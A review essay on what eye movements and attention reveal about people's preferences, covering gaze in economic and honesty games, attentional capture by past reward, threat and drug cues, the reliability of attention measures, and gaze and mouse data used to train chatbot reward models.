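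Webcams are less precise than laboratory trackers, and participants appeared to divide their attention almost evenly between the two payoffs, whereas Maeda and Hashimoto's students clearly looked more at their own. Imprecise recordings may therefore have hidden a small effect. Even so, the largest of these experiments replicated the finding about effort but not the one that most resembles concern for others.

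Its participants also belonged to teams formed with a colour-matching task. The odds of choosing the prosocial option were 4.6 times as high when the partner was on the participant's own team. But the share of attention to the partner's payoff, averaged over all countries, did not differ between own-team and other-team partners.

People can also study someone else's payoffs for selfish reasons. *Predicting choice behaviour in economic games using gaze data* (Byrne, Reynolds and colleagues, 2023) analysed 243 people playing against an algorithm that always chose its best strategy. When participants found the best reply, they had spent an average of 7.7 seconds looking at the algorithm's payoffs and 5.5 looking at their own. They presumably didn't care whether the algorithm did well, but they had to work out what it would do.

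### How haste changes generosity

Psychologists disagree about whether people's first impulse is selfish or generous, and experiments that hurry people have supported both answers. Teoh, Yao and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Attentional priorities drive effects of time pressure on altruistic choice* that the answer depends on which payoff a person looks at first. They showed 60 people proposals for dividing money with a stranger. Participants could accept a proposal, which always gave one person more than $50 and the other less, or reject it, which gave both people $50. They had 1.5 seconds to decide in half of the trials and 10 seconds in the rest.

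To explain the choices, Teoh and colleagues extended the aDDM. At each moment, the evidence for accepting is

$$V = a_S\, w_S\, S + a_O\, w_O\, O + w_F\, |S - O| + \text{noise}$$

where $S$ and $O$ are the payoffs to the participant and the other person, and the three $w$ terms are the weights she gives to her own payoff, the other's payoff and the gap between them. Each $a$ equals 1 while she looks at that payoff and less when she looks away. A payoff counts for nothing until she has looked at it once.

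Suppose the proposal gives her $40 and the stranger $90, so that accepting would cost her $10 and gain the stranger $40. Suppose also that she cares half as much about the stranger's money as about her own, and doesn't care about the gap between their payoffs. Counting both payoffs, accepting is worth $-10 + 0.5 \times 40 = 10$ to her. If she has read only her own payoff, it seems to be worth −10, and if she has read only the stranger's, +20. With 10 seconds she will read both and the order will hardly matter, but with 1.5 seconds she may decide before the second number has much influence. Time pressure then makes her more selfish if she reads her own payoff first and more generous if she reads the stranger's first.

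The results mostly fit this account. Participants chose generously 36.5% of the time when hurried and 41.1% when they had longer, but the difference disappeared in two replications. In the first 0.3 seconds of hurried trials, people looked more at their own payoffs on average. Those who did so most were less generous, and this link was stronger under time pressure.

Teoh and colleagues then tested whether the first look affects the choice. In an online experiment, 200 people clicked on each payoff to reveal it. The researchers had excluded another 196 under rules they set beforehand. In some trials participants chose which payoff to open first, and in others the program chose for them. Assigning the first look avoids the selection effects that made an earlier experiment in *The Power of Attention* hard to interpret, in which researchers steered people by interrupting their decisions. With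 only three seconds, people were less generous when they had to open their own payoff first than when they had to open the other person's first. This difference was about four fifths as large as in the trials where participants chose which payoff to open first. When people had more time, the difference was small and not statistically significant.

If a hurried person looks at her own payoff and then chooses selfishly, an observer shouldn't count the look and the choice as independent signs of selfishness, because the look may have helped cause the choice. This effect also seems stronger than that of showing a snack for longer, probably because people have to look at a payoff to learn what it is, whereas they already know what a chocolate bar is when they glance at it.

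The experiment also contains the best evidence that first looks express concern. People who were more generous when the program chose the order were more likely, when free to choose, to open the other person's payoff first. Their generosity in the forced trials can't have come from their own looking habits. But this only shows that choices predict gaze within one game on one day. It doesn't show whether gaze predicts anything that the choices don't capture.

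The layout of the eye-tracking experiment is a further worry, because each participant's own payoff stayed on the same side of the screen throughout. Teoh and colleagues varied the side between people, so a general habit of looking left can't explain why participants on average looked at their own payoffs first, but it could explain some of the differences between participants. Someone who always starts on the left will seem self-centred if her own payoff is there and considerate if it is on the right. Under time pressure, the position of her payoff may even affect how generously she acts.

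First looks also depend on the game. *The Games We Play*, a follow-up with 304 adults, compared games of pure altruism with games of cooperation and found that people looked for different information first in the two kinds of game, particularly when hurried. Measuring someone's concern for others from their first looks could therefore give different scores in different games.

### Reporting the more profitable number

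Honesty games have a correct answer and a wrong answer that pays better. In *Visual saliency influences ethical blind spots and (dis)honesty*, Pittarello, Frătescu and Mathôt (2019) showed people eight digits in a circle. A jittery line in the middle pointed at one digit but leaned slightly towards a neighbouring one, and participants had to report the digit it pointed at. Half of the 60 participants earned six cents for each correct answer. The others earned the value of the digit they reported in cents, right or wrong, so reporting an 8 paid eight cents.

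Participants paid for accuracy gave the right answer 72% of the time when the neighbouring digit was higher and 73% when it was lower. Those paid according to the digit they reported gave the right answer 34% of the time when the neighbouring digit was higher and 60% when it was lower. Their mistakes tended to increase their pay, and a few participants reported 8 nearly every time.

Pittarello and colleagues found that people looked early at the digit they would later report, even when it was wrong but profitable. They interpret this as an ethical blind spot, in which people quickly attend to tempting information at the expense of the honest answer. They improved on an experiment by Hochman and colleagues, in which one side of the screen paid more for many trials in a row, so people could have learned to look there. In their own experiment, the digits appeared in random places, so position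 can't explain the result.

But participants who earned nothing by lying also looked early at the digit they later reported. An early look therefore predicted the report without showing whether it was a lie or an honest mistake. The evidence of dishonesty is the difference between 34% and 60%, which comes from the reports alone. The digits were also large enough to read from the corner of the eye, so participants could have decided to report the 8 before looking at it, much as people may look at a snack they have already chosen. Pittarello and colleagues did not test whether gaze could identify dishonest reports by new participants.

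In a second experiment, Pittarello and colleagues made either the correct digit or its neighbour stand out more by changing its contrast with the background. All 30 participants earned more for higher digits, and they gave the correct answer more often when it was the more prominent one. They suggest that designers could encourage honesty by making the honest option more prominent. But the effect was weaker when the neighbour was worth more, which is when people had a reason to lie. That may be because correct answers were already down to 14% in those trials, which left little room for a further fall. The experiment also had no group paid for accuracy, and a faint digit is harder to read, so the contrast may have changed how often people made mistakes rather than how honest they were.

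### What gaze adds to choices

*Manipulating attention facilitates cooperation* (Lugrin, Konovalov and Ruff, 2025) comes closest to testing whether gaze predicts how new people will treat others. Its 88 participants played 192 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. The payoffs changed from round to round, and participants didn't learn their partner's choices until the end. They cooperated 23% of the time.

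The researchers trained a program on all participants but one, had it predict that person's choices, and repeated this for each participant. The best version used the payoffs on the screen and the person's first four fixations and last fixation. Its predicted cooperation rates correlated with the real ones at 0.78, so the link between gaze and cooperation carries over to new people. But the program predicted each decision from gaze during that same decision, including the last fixation, which may come after people have made up their minds.

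A few dozen of a participant's earlier choices would probably have predicted her later ones more accurately than the program did from her gaze. Among the 66 participants who didn't almost always make the same choice, cooperation rates in the first and second halves of the experiment had a correlation of 0.90. The comparison is a little unfair because the program had no data on earlier choices, but it suggests that gaze is most useful when an observer has no such data either.

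Teoh and colleagues fitted their model to each person's odd-numbered trials and used it to predict the even-numbered ones. For hurried choices, the correlation between predicted and actual generosity was 0.91, compared with 0.78 for a model that ignored gaze. For the change in generosity caused by time pressure, the correlations were 0.48 and 0.22. Gaze improved both predictions, but the model was given gaze data from the trials it was predicting, and it was tested on the same people in the same game. In a stricter test, Byrne and colleagues predicted the strategies of new players from recordings that stopped well before the choice, and lost only a little accuracy. None of these studies has done the same for concern for others, or used gaze in one game to predict how kindly a person will behave in another.

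Studies that measured people's concern for others through both gaze and choices have tended to find that the two agree. *Eye tracking social preferences* (2016) inferred what participants cared about first from their choices and then from their eye movements, and the results broadly matched. This agreement supports both measures, but the closer it is, the less researchers can learn from gaze that choices don't already show.

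Lugrin and colleagues' experiment suggests a way to get more information from gaze. They randomized where the options appeared on the screen, and participants looked first at the top row in 68% of rounds. Participants spent longer on the row showing what would happen if their partner cooperated when it was at the top, yet they cooperated slightly more when it was at the bottom (25% of the time, compared with 22%). Layout therefore changed both gaze and choices, while the researchers' estimate of people's concern for others stayed about the same. Time spent on that row also correlated more strongly with cooperation when the row was at the bottom (0.49) than when it was at the top (0.10). People tend to look at the top out of habit but need some interest to look at the bottom, so time spent on the bottom row reveals more about a person. Lugrin and colleagues had no hypothesis about this difference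 beforehand, so it needs a fresh test. If it holds up, researchers should put the information they care about where people wouldn't look by default.

Gaze may also be related to people's reasons for a choice, which the choice alone doesn't reveal. Garon, Lavallée and colleagues (2018), in *Visual encoding of social cues predicts sociomoral reasoning*, showed 60 people photographs of everyday dilemmas, such as finding a wallet that a stranger has just dropped while friends suggest keeping the money. Eye movements did not predict what participants decided. But those who fixated more often on social cues gave reasons that scored higher for moral maturity, on a scale that ranks fear of punishment below principles such as the right to property. More engaged participants might both look around more and explain themselves better, so the link may have little to do with values.

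Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup's experiment with teams gives the clearest example of gaze showing something that choices don't. A digit on the screen told participants which team their partner was on, and in 53% of decisions they never looked at it. At the end, the researchers asked participants whether they wanted to know the team of one last partner. Those who said yes had looked at the digit more often in the earlier rounds, and they gave about 10% less to a partner from the other team. Those who said no showed no significant bias, even when the researchers told them the team anyway. When someone treats both teams equally, gaze can show whether she knew her partner's team and disregarded it or never checked, which her choices can't show, but only if the webcam is precise enough to catch a glance at a single small digit.

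## Attention caught by past reward, threat and addiction

People in the snack and money-sharing experiments mostly looked at things that could affect their choice. But attention also goes to things that no longer matter. In *Value-driven attentional capture*, Anderson, Laurent and Yantis (2011) produced this effect in the laboratory by paying people to find certain colours and then ending the payments.

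### Colours that used to pay

In their first experiment, 26 people searched through coloured circles for one that was red or green, and reported whether the line inside it was vertical or horizontal. For half of them, a correct answer on a red circle earned five cents 80% of the time and one cent otherwise, while green had the opposite odds. For the other half, the colours were swapped. Nobody told the participants about the difference, so they had to learn it over 1,008 trials.

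The payments then stopped. For another 480 trials, the researchers told participants to ignore colour and look for the one shape that differed from the others. That shape was never red or green, but one of the other shapes was on half of the trials. Anderson and colleagues also ran a shorter version with double the pay and invited those participants back 4 to 21 days later to repeat the unpaid part.

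| Average response time in the unpaid part | Neither old colour present | Worse-paid colour present | Better-paid colour present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 people, long training | 665 ms | 673 ms | 681 ms |
| 24 people, short training | 667 ms | 675 ms | 682 ms |
| 19 of those 24, days later | 614 ms | 624 ms | 630 ms |

The better-paid colour slowed people by 15 or 16 milliseconds each time, a little over 2%, without causing significantly more mistakes. People also took 66 milliseconds longer to find a target in the spot where that colour had just been, which suggests their attention had gone there and was slow to return.

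Red and green did not slow eight people who had skipped the training or ten who had trained for a flat fee. But ten is a small group, and even the colour with the lower reward slowed people by 8 to 10 milliseconds, so some of the effect might come from just having searched for a colour. Later experiments by Le Pelley and colleagues avoided this problem because participants never had to find the coloured shape. Its colour only signalled how much the trial was worth, and the colour that signalled a higher reward still slowed them more.

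Psychologists call this value-driven attentional capture, where "value" means learned reward. The participants had no reason to care about red for its own sake. They wanted money, and red had been a sign of it, so red kept drawing their attention after the payments ended. An observer who didn't know about the payments would probably conclude that the participants valued red. Comparing people helps with a fire alarm, because it draws everyone's attention, but here it would make the mistake worse, because people without the training would ignore red.

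### How robust the effect is

The effect has held up well on average. *The role of selective attention in value-modulated attentional capture* (Garre-Frutos, Vadillo and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis by Rusz and colleagues that put its size at 0.35, which means the average slowing is 0.35 times the standard deviation of people's slowing scores. If those scores follow a bell curve, about 64% of participants are slower when the high-reward colour is present.

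Past reward may leave this trace only if people attend to the signal. Garre-Frutos and colleagues had 153 people search for a diamond while the colour of a circle signalled whether the trial's points would be multiplied by ten. Occasionally, one group had to report the circle's colour and the other had to report which side it was on. The high-reward colour slowed the first group by about 10 milliseconds. It slowed the second by about 1 millisecond, which could easily be chance. When the researchers pooled these results with earlier experiments of the same design, the effect size was 0.36 when people had attended to the colour or knew what it meant, and 0.08 when they hadn't.

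It is less clear how long the trace lasts. In *On the reliability of value-modulated attentional capture* (2024), Garre-Frutos, Vadillo and colleagues told 182 people halfway through the experiment that they could earn no more points. The colour that had signalled high rewards still slowed them by about 12 milliseconds over the next 288 trials, with no sign of fading. But these participants had also lost points for mistakes. *The effect of reward and punishment on the extinction of attentional capture* reports that the slowing persisted in people who had lost points for mistakes, but shrank to a statistically insignificant 5 milliseconds in people who had only gained points. People who had lost points may have learned to respond carefully whenever the high-reward colour appeared, in which case some of the lasting slowdown is caution. Caution is a poor explanation for the original experiments,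 where people who made mistakes only lost the chance of a payment and the effect was still there days later.

### When people know that the reward has gone

*Effects of outcome revaluation on attentional prioritisation of reward-related stimuli* (Le, Watson and Le Pelley, 2024) used an eye tracker to test whether attention follows what people currently believe a reward is worth. Students won a fruit by looking quickly at a diamond. One kind of fruit was worth 500 points and another 10, and the colour of a circle elsewhere on the screen signalled which was on offer. Looking at that circle cancelled the fruit. Earlier experiments with this design had found that people look at the circle anyway, and more often when it signals the larger reward, even though they lose more points by doing so.

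After the training, Le and colleagues told one group that both fruits were now worth 10 points. People in this group still tended to look at the colour that had signalled the valuable fruit, even as they kept winning fruits at the new value. In another experiment, the researchers swapped the two values. People's attention didn't switch when they were told about the swap, only after they had won fruits at the new values. Le and colleagues suggest that people make the effort to update their attention only when one reward is worth more than the other.

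These results challenge Archer's view that finding something salient is a judgement about what matters. The students had every reason to judge the two fruits equal, but one colour still drew their eyes more. Archer could reply, as with the fire alarm, that the colour merely stood out.

### Threats and drug cues

Anxiety can also direct attention in ways that a person doesn't endorse. Someone who fears spiders may agree that the one on the ceiling is harmless but still keep checking where it is.

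Researchers have usually measured attention to threat with the dot-probe task. Two pictures, such as an angry face and a neutral one, appear together, and then a target replaces one of them. The participant reports where the target is. If she was attending to the angry face, she should respond faster when the target appears in its place, so her score is

$$\text{bias} = \text{average time}_{\text{target replaces neutral}} - \text{average time}_{\text{target replaces threat}}$$

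A positive score could mean she is quick to notice threats or slow to turn away from them, and the task can't separate the two. Groups of more and less anxious people tend to differ on this score, according to *The talking heads attentional bias assessment task*, a 2026 paper that proposes a replacement for the task. However, *The threat sensitivity scale* points out that many studies have found no bias towards threat even in people with clinical anxiety.

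Addiction studies usually use pictures or words related to a drug. Anderson and Kim (2018), in *Test–retest reliability of value-driven attentional capture*, summarise many experiments in which drug cues drew dependent or heavy users' attention more than other people's. Stronger attention to the cues was associated with stronger craving. In several studies it also predicted treatment outcomes, though several others failed to replicate this.

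Drug cues could capture attention partly through the same kind of learning that made the coloured circles capture it. A smoker has seen a lighter just before getting nicotine thousands of times, and deciding to quit doesn't undo what she learned. Anderson and colleagues caution that addiction involves more than ordinary reward learning, because drugs act directly on the brain's reward system.

### A desire the person disowns

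A sceptic could argue that the smoker's gaze is better evidence of what she wants than her words are. On this view, she tells her doctor and family that she wants to quit, which is what they hope to hear, but keeps looking at other people's cigarettes because she wants one. The link with craving supports part of this reading. Anderson and colleagues also describe a learned "wanting", triggered by cues, that can override a person's intention to abstain, so the desire may be strong enough to determine what she does.

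But attention can outlast a desire. Le and colleagues describe experiments in which people learned that certain images signalled a drink, drank until they wanted no more, and still attended to the images. A similar experiment with the smell of chocolate found some sign that attention fell once people had eaten their fill, so the evidence is mixed. In both designs, people lost nothing by attending to the images, and they may have done it on purpose. Still, we can't tell from a former smoker's glance at a lighter alone whether it comes from a current craving or from years of learning.

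Even if the craving is real, she can want a cigarette badly without valuing smoking or thinking that it adds anything to her life. The sceptic must also show that her wish to quit is insincere or shallower than the craving, and gaze provides no evidence for that. Her behaviour over a longer period would be more relevant. If she takes up smoking again and, with nobody left to please, stops saying that she ought to quit, the sceptic has a good case. If she relapses, regrets it and pays for another course of treatment, her attention shows what she is struggling against. Anyone who wanted to help her would need to know that, but it would be a mistake to treat smoking as her goal, just as it would be a mistake to treat unwashed hands as the goal of the parent who can't stop thinking about them.

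### Reliable for groups, unreliable for individuals

All of this assumes that researchers can measure how strongly a particular person's attention goes to a cue, but with the dot-probe task they mostly can't. One check is internal consistency, or how well a person's scores on different parts of the same test agree. Psychologists usually want a figure of at least 0.7. *The talking heads attentional bias assessment task* cites figures of 0.22 and 0.27 from earlier research. In *Emotional information-processing correlates of positive mental health in adolescence*, the figures for 448 adolescents were 0.02 for angry faces, 0.17 for happy ones and −0.07 for faces in pain, and the researchers left the scores out of their analysis. *No Evidence of Reliability Across 36 Variations of the Emotional Dot-Probe Task* reports tests on 9,600 people, using 36 versions with different pictures, timings and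 layouts. None had a reliability above zero, and anxious participants' scores were about as unreliable as everyone else's.

Where people look can be a much more reliable measure than how much they slow down. Anderson and Kim trained 30 people on colours that earned them money, then tested them while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. They repeated the training and testing with the 23 who came back four to five weeks later. How often a person looked first at the higher-paying colour was strongly correlated between visits (0.80), but how much that colour slowed them was not (0.11). With only 23 people, the true correlations could plausibly be from 0.6 to 0.9 for gaze and from −0.3 to 0.5 for slowing.

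The comparison also slightly favours gaze, because the slowing score is a difference between two averages, each with its own noise, while the gaze score is a single percentage. Someone whose eyes often land on the wrong shape would get a high percentage on both visits. Anderson and Kim controlled for how often each person looked at an ordinary wrong shape, and gaze scores from the first visit still predicted those from the second. They did not control for looks at the worse-paid colour, so the stable part of the score might come more from having searched for a colour than from the money. They also warn against drawing strong conclusions about any one person from the gaze score.

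It may seem odd that an effect can appear in experiment after experiment and yet be so hard to measure in one person. *A Pictorial Dot Probe Task to Assess Food-Related Attentional Bias in Youth* explains this "reliability paradox". Experimenters want everyone in a group to respond alike, so that the effect of a treatment stands out. Researchers who want to rank people need them to differ, because

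$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\text{variance of true scores}}{\text{variance of true scores} + \text{variance of errors}}$$

If a colour slowed every person by exactly 12 milliseconds, the effect would be as robust as possible, but true scores would not vary between people. Reliability would therefore be zero, and any ranking would be noise. The 2024 experiment by Garre-Frutos and colleagues had a milder version of this problem. In its last 48 trials, the average slowing was about 10 milliseconds, while individual scores had a standard deviation of about 62 milliseconds. Across 182 people the errors largely cancelled out and the average was significantly above zero, but one participant's score of 40 milliseconds would have meant very little.

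Longer tests improve reliability. Garre-Frutos and colleagues calculated reliability for 288 ways of processing their data. It was typically 0.59 while people were earning points and 0.48 afterwards, but it ranged from 0 to 0.85, and using more trials made the largest difference. By a standard formula, a test with a reliability of 0.2 has to be 16 times as long to reach 0.8, provided that the extra trials measure the same thing. They may not if people are still learning or getting tired.

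### What noise does to a correlation

Unreliable measures also hide real relationships. Suppose that smokers' attention to cigarettes and their desire to smoke truly have a correlation of 0.5. A researcher measures attention with a reliability of 0.2 and desire with a reliability of 0.8. On average, the correlation she finds will be

$$0.5 \times \sqrt{0.2 \times 0.8} = 0.5 \times \sqrt{0.16} = 0.20$$

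She would need about 194 smokers to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that small. If a gaze measure raised the reliability of the attention score to 0.8, the expected correlation would be 0.40, and 47 smokers would be enough.

Finding no relationship with a poor measure is therefore only weak evidence that none exists. Kappenman, Farrens and colleagues (2014), in *Behavioral and ERP measures of attentional bias to threat*, found that dot-probe reaction times did not correlate with anxiety. Anxious people may attend to threat no more than others do, or the scores may have been too noisy to show a relationship. Reported relationships also need caution, especially when they come from small samples. Anderson and colleagues found that more impulsive people were more distracted by the better-paid colour after the long training, but not after the short one. *The effect of reward and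 punishment on the extinction of attentional capture* compared the slowing with two measures of rash behaviour, and only one of eight correlations was significant.

The other limit is how closely attention and desire are related, which a better eye tracker can't change. Suppose the researcher picks two smokers at random and guesses that the one with the higher attention score has the stronger desire to smoke. If attention and desire each follow a bell curve and their true correlation is 0.5, she will be right about 57% of the time with the unreliable measure, 65% with the reliable one and 67% with a perfect one.

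## Gaze and mouse data for training chatbots

A measure too noisy to describe one person can still be useful when developers pool it over thousands of people to train a chatbot. Developers also have a practical reason to want such data, because few users give feedback on a chatbot's answers but nearly all leave traces of how they read them. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 1–3% of users give feedback.

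Software records the position of a reader's eyes or mouse many times a second and matches each position to a character in the chatbot's answer. It then computes features from the recording, such as how long the reader spent on the answer and the furthest character she reached. Researchers collect these features from people who also say which of two answers they prefer, and train a program to predict that choice from the features. They then train a chatbot on the predicted choices, for example with direct preference optimization (DPO).

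### Gaze that nobody recorded

Much of the research so far has not recorded people's gaze. Eye tracking is expensive, and most public preference datasets contain no gaze data, so in *Seeing Eye to AI*, Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024) used two existing models to estimate from a text how long people would look at each word. They gave these estimates to a reward model along with the text and measured how often the model scored the preferred answer higher. On OASST1, a public collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and rated, accuracy rose from about 66% to between 70% and 71.5%, depending on the base model. On HelpSteer2, it rose from about 54% to between 59% and 62%.

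These gains can't come from knowing what the raters looked at. The estimated gaze $g$ is computed from the prompt $x$ and the answer $y$, so a model that already made perfect use of the text would gain nothing from it:

$$P(\text{pick} \mid x, y_1, y_2, g(x,y_1), g(x,y_2)) = P(\text{pick} \mid x, y_1, y_2)$$

Real reward models fall short of that. This one learned from only about 6,600 comparisons in OASST1, and information about which words tend to hold readers' attention may have helped it use the text better. But that information comes from other people reading other texts, so it describes how people read in general and includes nothing about the person who made the choice.

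*Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, November 2026) refined the method. People who read from left to right take in about 3–4 letters to the left of the point they are looking at and 14–15 to the right. Lee and colleagues spread each word's estimated reading time over its neighbours, with the width of the spread learned during training. In their best setup, accuracy on OASST1 rose from 69.2% to 74.8%. The learned spread was wider on the right, as in human reading, but a version that spread the time equally in both directions reached 74.2%, so much of the benefit may come from smoothing out errors in the estimates.

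The largest gain in accuracy, from 65.7% to 74.2%, was on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which an AI model rated the answers. Estimates of human gaze helped predict these ratings even though no human gave them, so such estimates can raise accuracy without revealing anything about what a human rater cared about.

Estimated gaze can also speed up training. In RLHF, the reward model gives one score $R$ to a whole answer, which tells the chatbot little about which words earned it. Galliamov, Titov and Pershin (2025), in *Enhancing RLHF with Human Gaze Modeling*, divided the score among the words according to their estimated reading times $t_i$:

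$$r_i = R \, \frac{e^{t_i}}{\sum_j e^{t_j}}$$

Nouns and verbs, which readers tend to look at longest, get larger shares of the score than words like "to". In the main experiments, training with this method, or with a reward model that used estimated gaze, converged 1.5 to 2 times as fast as training without gaze, and the finished chatbots were about as good. Dividing the score this way helped the chatbot learn sooner to produce what the reward model already scored highly, but it did not change how the reward model scored whole answers.

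### Real readers in a laboratory

In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) used a laboratory eye tracker to record how 24 people read answers they were judging. Each participant read about 30 prompts from OASST1 and two answers to each prompt, shown one after the other. They rated both answers and then picked the better one.

Rejected answers took longer to read per word. The difference was about 0.2 standard deviations, so if the differences follow a bell curve, the rejected answer was slower to read in about 58% of pairs. Word length doesn't explain this, because the preferred answers had slightly longer words, which take longer to read. The rejected answers may have been confusing or badly written.

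However, the "preferred" and "rejected" labels come from the original dataset, not from the 24 readers. The researchers kept those labels because developers would use them for training. The result therefore links how the 24 readers read the texts to how a different group judged them, so it is better evidence about the texts than about anyone's preferences.

The researchers also ran one of the gaze-estimating models on the same answers. Its estimates differed less between preferred and rejected answers than the recordings did. On the pairs where the readers were unanimous, only the recorded differences were significant. This is a reason to doubt that estimated gaze can replace recorded gaze. Lopez Cardona, Abadal and Arapakis propose a direct comparison in *Improving Vision-LLMs with Human Cognitive Signals*. They would record people's eyes during annotation and train models on both recorded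 and estimated gaze.

### Crowd workers with webcams

Chang and colleagues collected their data under conditions closer to ordinary use. Their dataset, IFLLM, covers 1,336 tasks done by 59 workers recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. In each task, a worker chose a topic from a list of Wikipedia subjects and asked a chatbot at least three questions about it. The researchers used the worker's own webcam to estimate gaze, and logged gaze and mouse positions about ten times a second. In 695 tasks, two chatbots answered side by side and the worker said which answer was better.

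These picks were hard to predict from the text because the chatbots rarely made obvious mistakes and the researchers had chosen topics that workers would have heard of but not know well. A language model trained on the text alone predicted the pick 55% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 53% of the time without any training on the task. Chang and colleagues then trained a random forest, a program that combines the predictions of many simple decision trees, on features of gaze, mouse movement and text length.

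They used the predictions to train eight small language models. Each model first learned to imitate the answers in the dataset, and then went through a variant of DPO that gives more weight to confident predictions. GPT-4.1-mini scored the models' answers to 300 questions before and after this last stage, on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Source of the picks used in training | Agreement with workers' picks | Average rise in judged quality |
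|---|---|---|
| Predictions from text alone | 55% | 0.12 |
| Predictions from gaze, without mouse | 61% | 0.11 |
| Predictions from mouse, without gaze | 63% | 0.35 |
| Predictions from gaze and mouse | 64% | 0.19 |
| The workers' own picks | – | 0.11 |

The 64% accuracy is probably an overestimate. Chang and colleagues chose the 50 most useful features by looking at all of the data, including the picks they later used to test the program, so some features may have qualified only because they happened to match those picks. When the random forest used every feature, its accuracy was 61%, so the gain over text alone may be nearer 5 percentage points than 9.

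Some of the remaining accuracy could also come from behaviour after the decision. Several features cover the whole recording, including the time when workers were entering their answers. If a worker looked back at the answer she had just chosen, or moved her mouse across it, the program would be detecting a choice she had already made. Chang and colleagues also included versions of the features that leave out their best estimate of these periods, but didn't test those versions alone.

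### Scrolling, length and the trouble with gaze

The mouse was a better guide than the webcam largely because people have to scroll. When an answer fits in its box, the mouse can sit anywhere while the worker reads, and Chang and colleagues found only a weak correlation between mouse and gaze. With a longer answer, the worker has to move the mouse into the box to scroll, so its position follows her reading. The random forest relied much more on gaze when the answers were short.

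This makes the mouse signal depend on the design of the website. A phone has no mouse, and on a page that scrolls as a whole, the pointer could stay in one place. Layout also affected gaze. Workers concentrated on the opening words of the right-hand answer, but on the end of the first line and the start of the following lines in the left-hand one. They also read the left-hand answer faster.

Workers were more likely to prefer an answer the further they had read into it, although the effect levelled off at both ends. People may abandon answers they dislike. But someone who finds what she needs in the first line may also stop there, and the program would then wrongly predict that she disliked the answer. Training on such predictions could reward answers that are slow to get to the point. In this experiment, however, answers became about 11% shorter after training on the mouse-based predictions.

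Oddly, adding gaze made the predictions slightly more accurate but nearly halved the improvement in the chatbots. Chang and colleagues suggest that the random forest overfitted, learning accidental patterns in the noisy webcam data that don't hold for other answers. Choosing the features on all of the data would hide this problem by making accidental patterns look useful. The training method may have made things worse, since it gives extra weight to predictions that are both wrong and confident.

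The results for answers of different lengths fit this explanation. For short answers, where gaze is most informative, the chatbots improved by about 0.2 points with or without gaze data. For long answers, they improved by 0.43 points without it and 0.23 with it.

The harm is still not certain. The gap between 0.35 and 0.19 is only about twice its standard error, and leaving out gaze gave the larger improvement in only five of the eight models. The gap between 0.19 and the 0.11 from the workers' own picks could easily be due to chance. The comparison with those picks is also uneven. They came without a confidence estimate, so Chang and colleagues trained on them with a version of DPO that weights every pick equally.

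As a check on GPT-4.1-mini's scores, paid human raters also rated one model's answers to 30 prompts. They rated the answers higher after the model was trained on gaze and mouse data together than before. But the raters agreed only loosely with each other, and the check did not include the mouse-only version, which had improved the most.

### Predicting the answer people would have given

All of these reward models learn to predict what people say they prefer, and researchers judge them by their accuracy. A perfectly accurate model could save people the trouble of answering, but it would reproduce the faults in their answers, because training would have counted it as an error whenever the model followed attention data that pointed to a different choice.

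Suppose the patient who values having a say in her treatment asks two chatbots about an operation. One reassures her, and the other sets out the alternatives. She picks the reassuring answer after rereading the paragraph on alternatives three times. That rereading might be the best evidence of what she values, and it is the kind of evidence that made attention seem worth measuring. If many people behaved as she did, a program trained to predict their choices from their attention would become more accurate by counting rereading against an answer or ignoring it.

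Accuracy can even improve when workers have no preference. Many of them were comparing two competent answers about something they barely knew, so some of their picks were probably what Ghafouri and colleagues call non-attitudes. A worker with no opinion might pick the answer she happened to have read further into. The features would then help predict her pick and raise the program's accuracy, although she didn't care which answer won. This is plausible because people in the snack experiments became slightly more likely to choose whatever the experimenters showed them for longer.

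In *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation*, Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 30 people as they compared pairs of AI-generated images, 1,800 pairs in all. Their program correctly predicted 76% of choices from the last fixation alone and 68% from the other gaze features. The first fixation predicted choices no better than chance. People looked about equally at both images until roughly a second before they pressed the key, then turned to the one they chose.

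As with the snacks, people may have already decided before their last fixation. The 68% is more interesting, because over the whole trial people also returned more often to the image they would choose (3.3 times, compared with 2.9 for the other). But it is still only a prediction of the choice, which a key press records without error. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that training reward models on gaze alone would be premature.

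Researchers can avoid this circularity when a task has a standard that doesn't depend on preferences. *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* (2026) describes a model that learned where to look in an image from recorded gaze, and was then trained further with rewards mostly for answering questions correctly. *AlEYEgnment* (2025) reports that adding gaze to DPO improved a model's judgements of which sentences are grammatical. Researchers could have seen from the scores if gaze had misled these models, but they have no answer key for what someone values.

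### What a pick leaves out

Defenders of implicit feedback can accept all this and still argue that attention data adds information that a pick lacks. A pick shows which answer a person preferred, but not how strongly she preferred it, how sure she was or how much of the answer she had read.

If a developer knows that someone strongly prefers A to C but only slightly prefers A to B, the developer can infer that she prefers B to C without asking. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) tries to infer the strength of preferences from how quickly people answer, since quick answers often go with strong preferences. But some people are slow at everything, and long texts take longer to read, so the method compares response times only within similar groups, such as one person's answers, and uses only the order of the times. In simulations, it matched the standard method with 61–83%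 as much data.

The simulated people answered faster when their preferences were stronger, so the result shows that the method can exploit this pattern if it exists. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) also reports better results on image comparisons when a model learned from decision times as well as choices. The evidence from reading is less encouraging. When Chang and colleagues tried to predict workers' ratings of single answers on a scale from 1 to 5, the features explained only about 5% of the variation. This may be partly because many workers gave nearly every answer in a session the same score.

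There is better evidence that gaze reflects confidence. Participants in the image experiment said after each choice whether their confidence was low, medium or high. A program could tell high confidence from low or medium 66% of the time using the number of times they had looked back and forth between the images, compared with 58% using response time and 55% by always guessing the more common category. Participants took longer when they were unsure, and they also switched between images more often per second (0.38 times, compared with 0.31 when they were highly confident).

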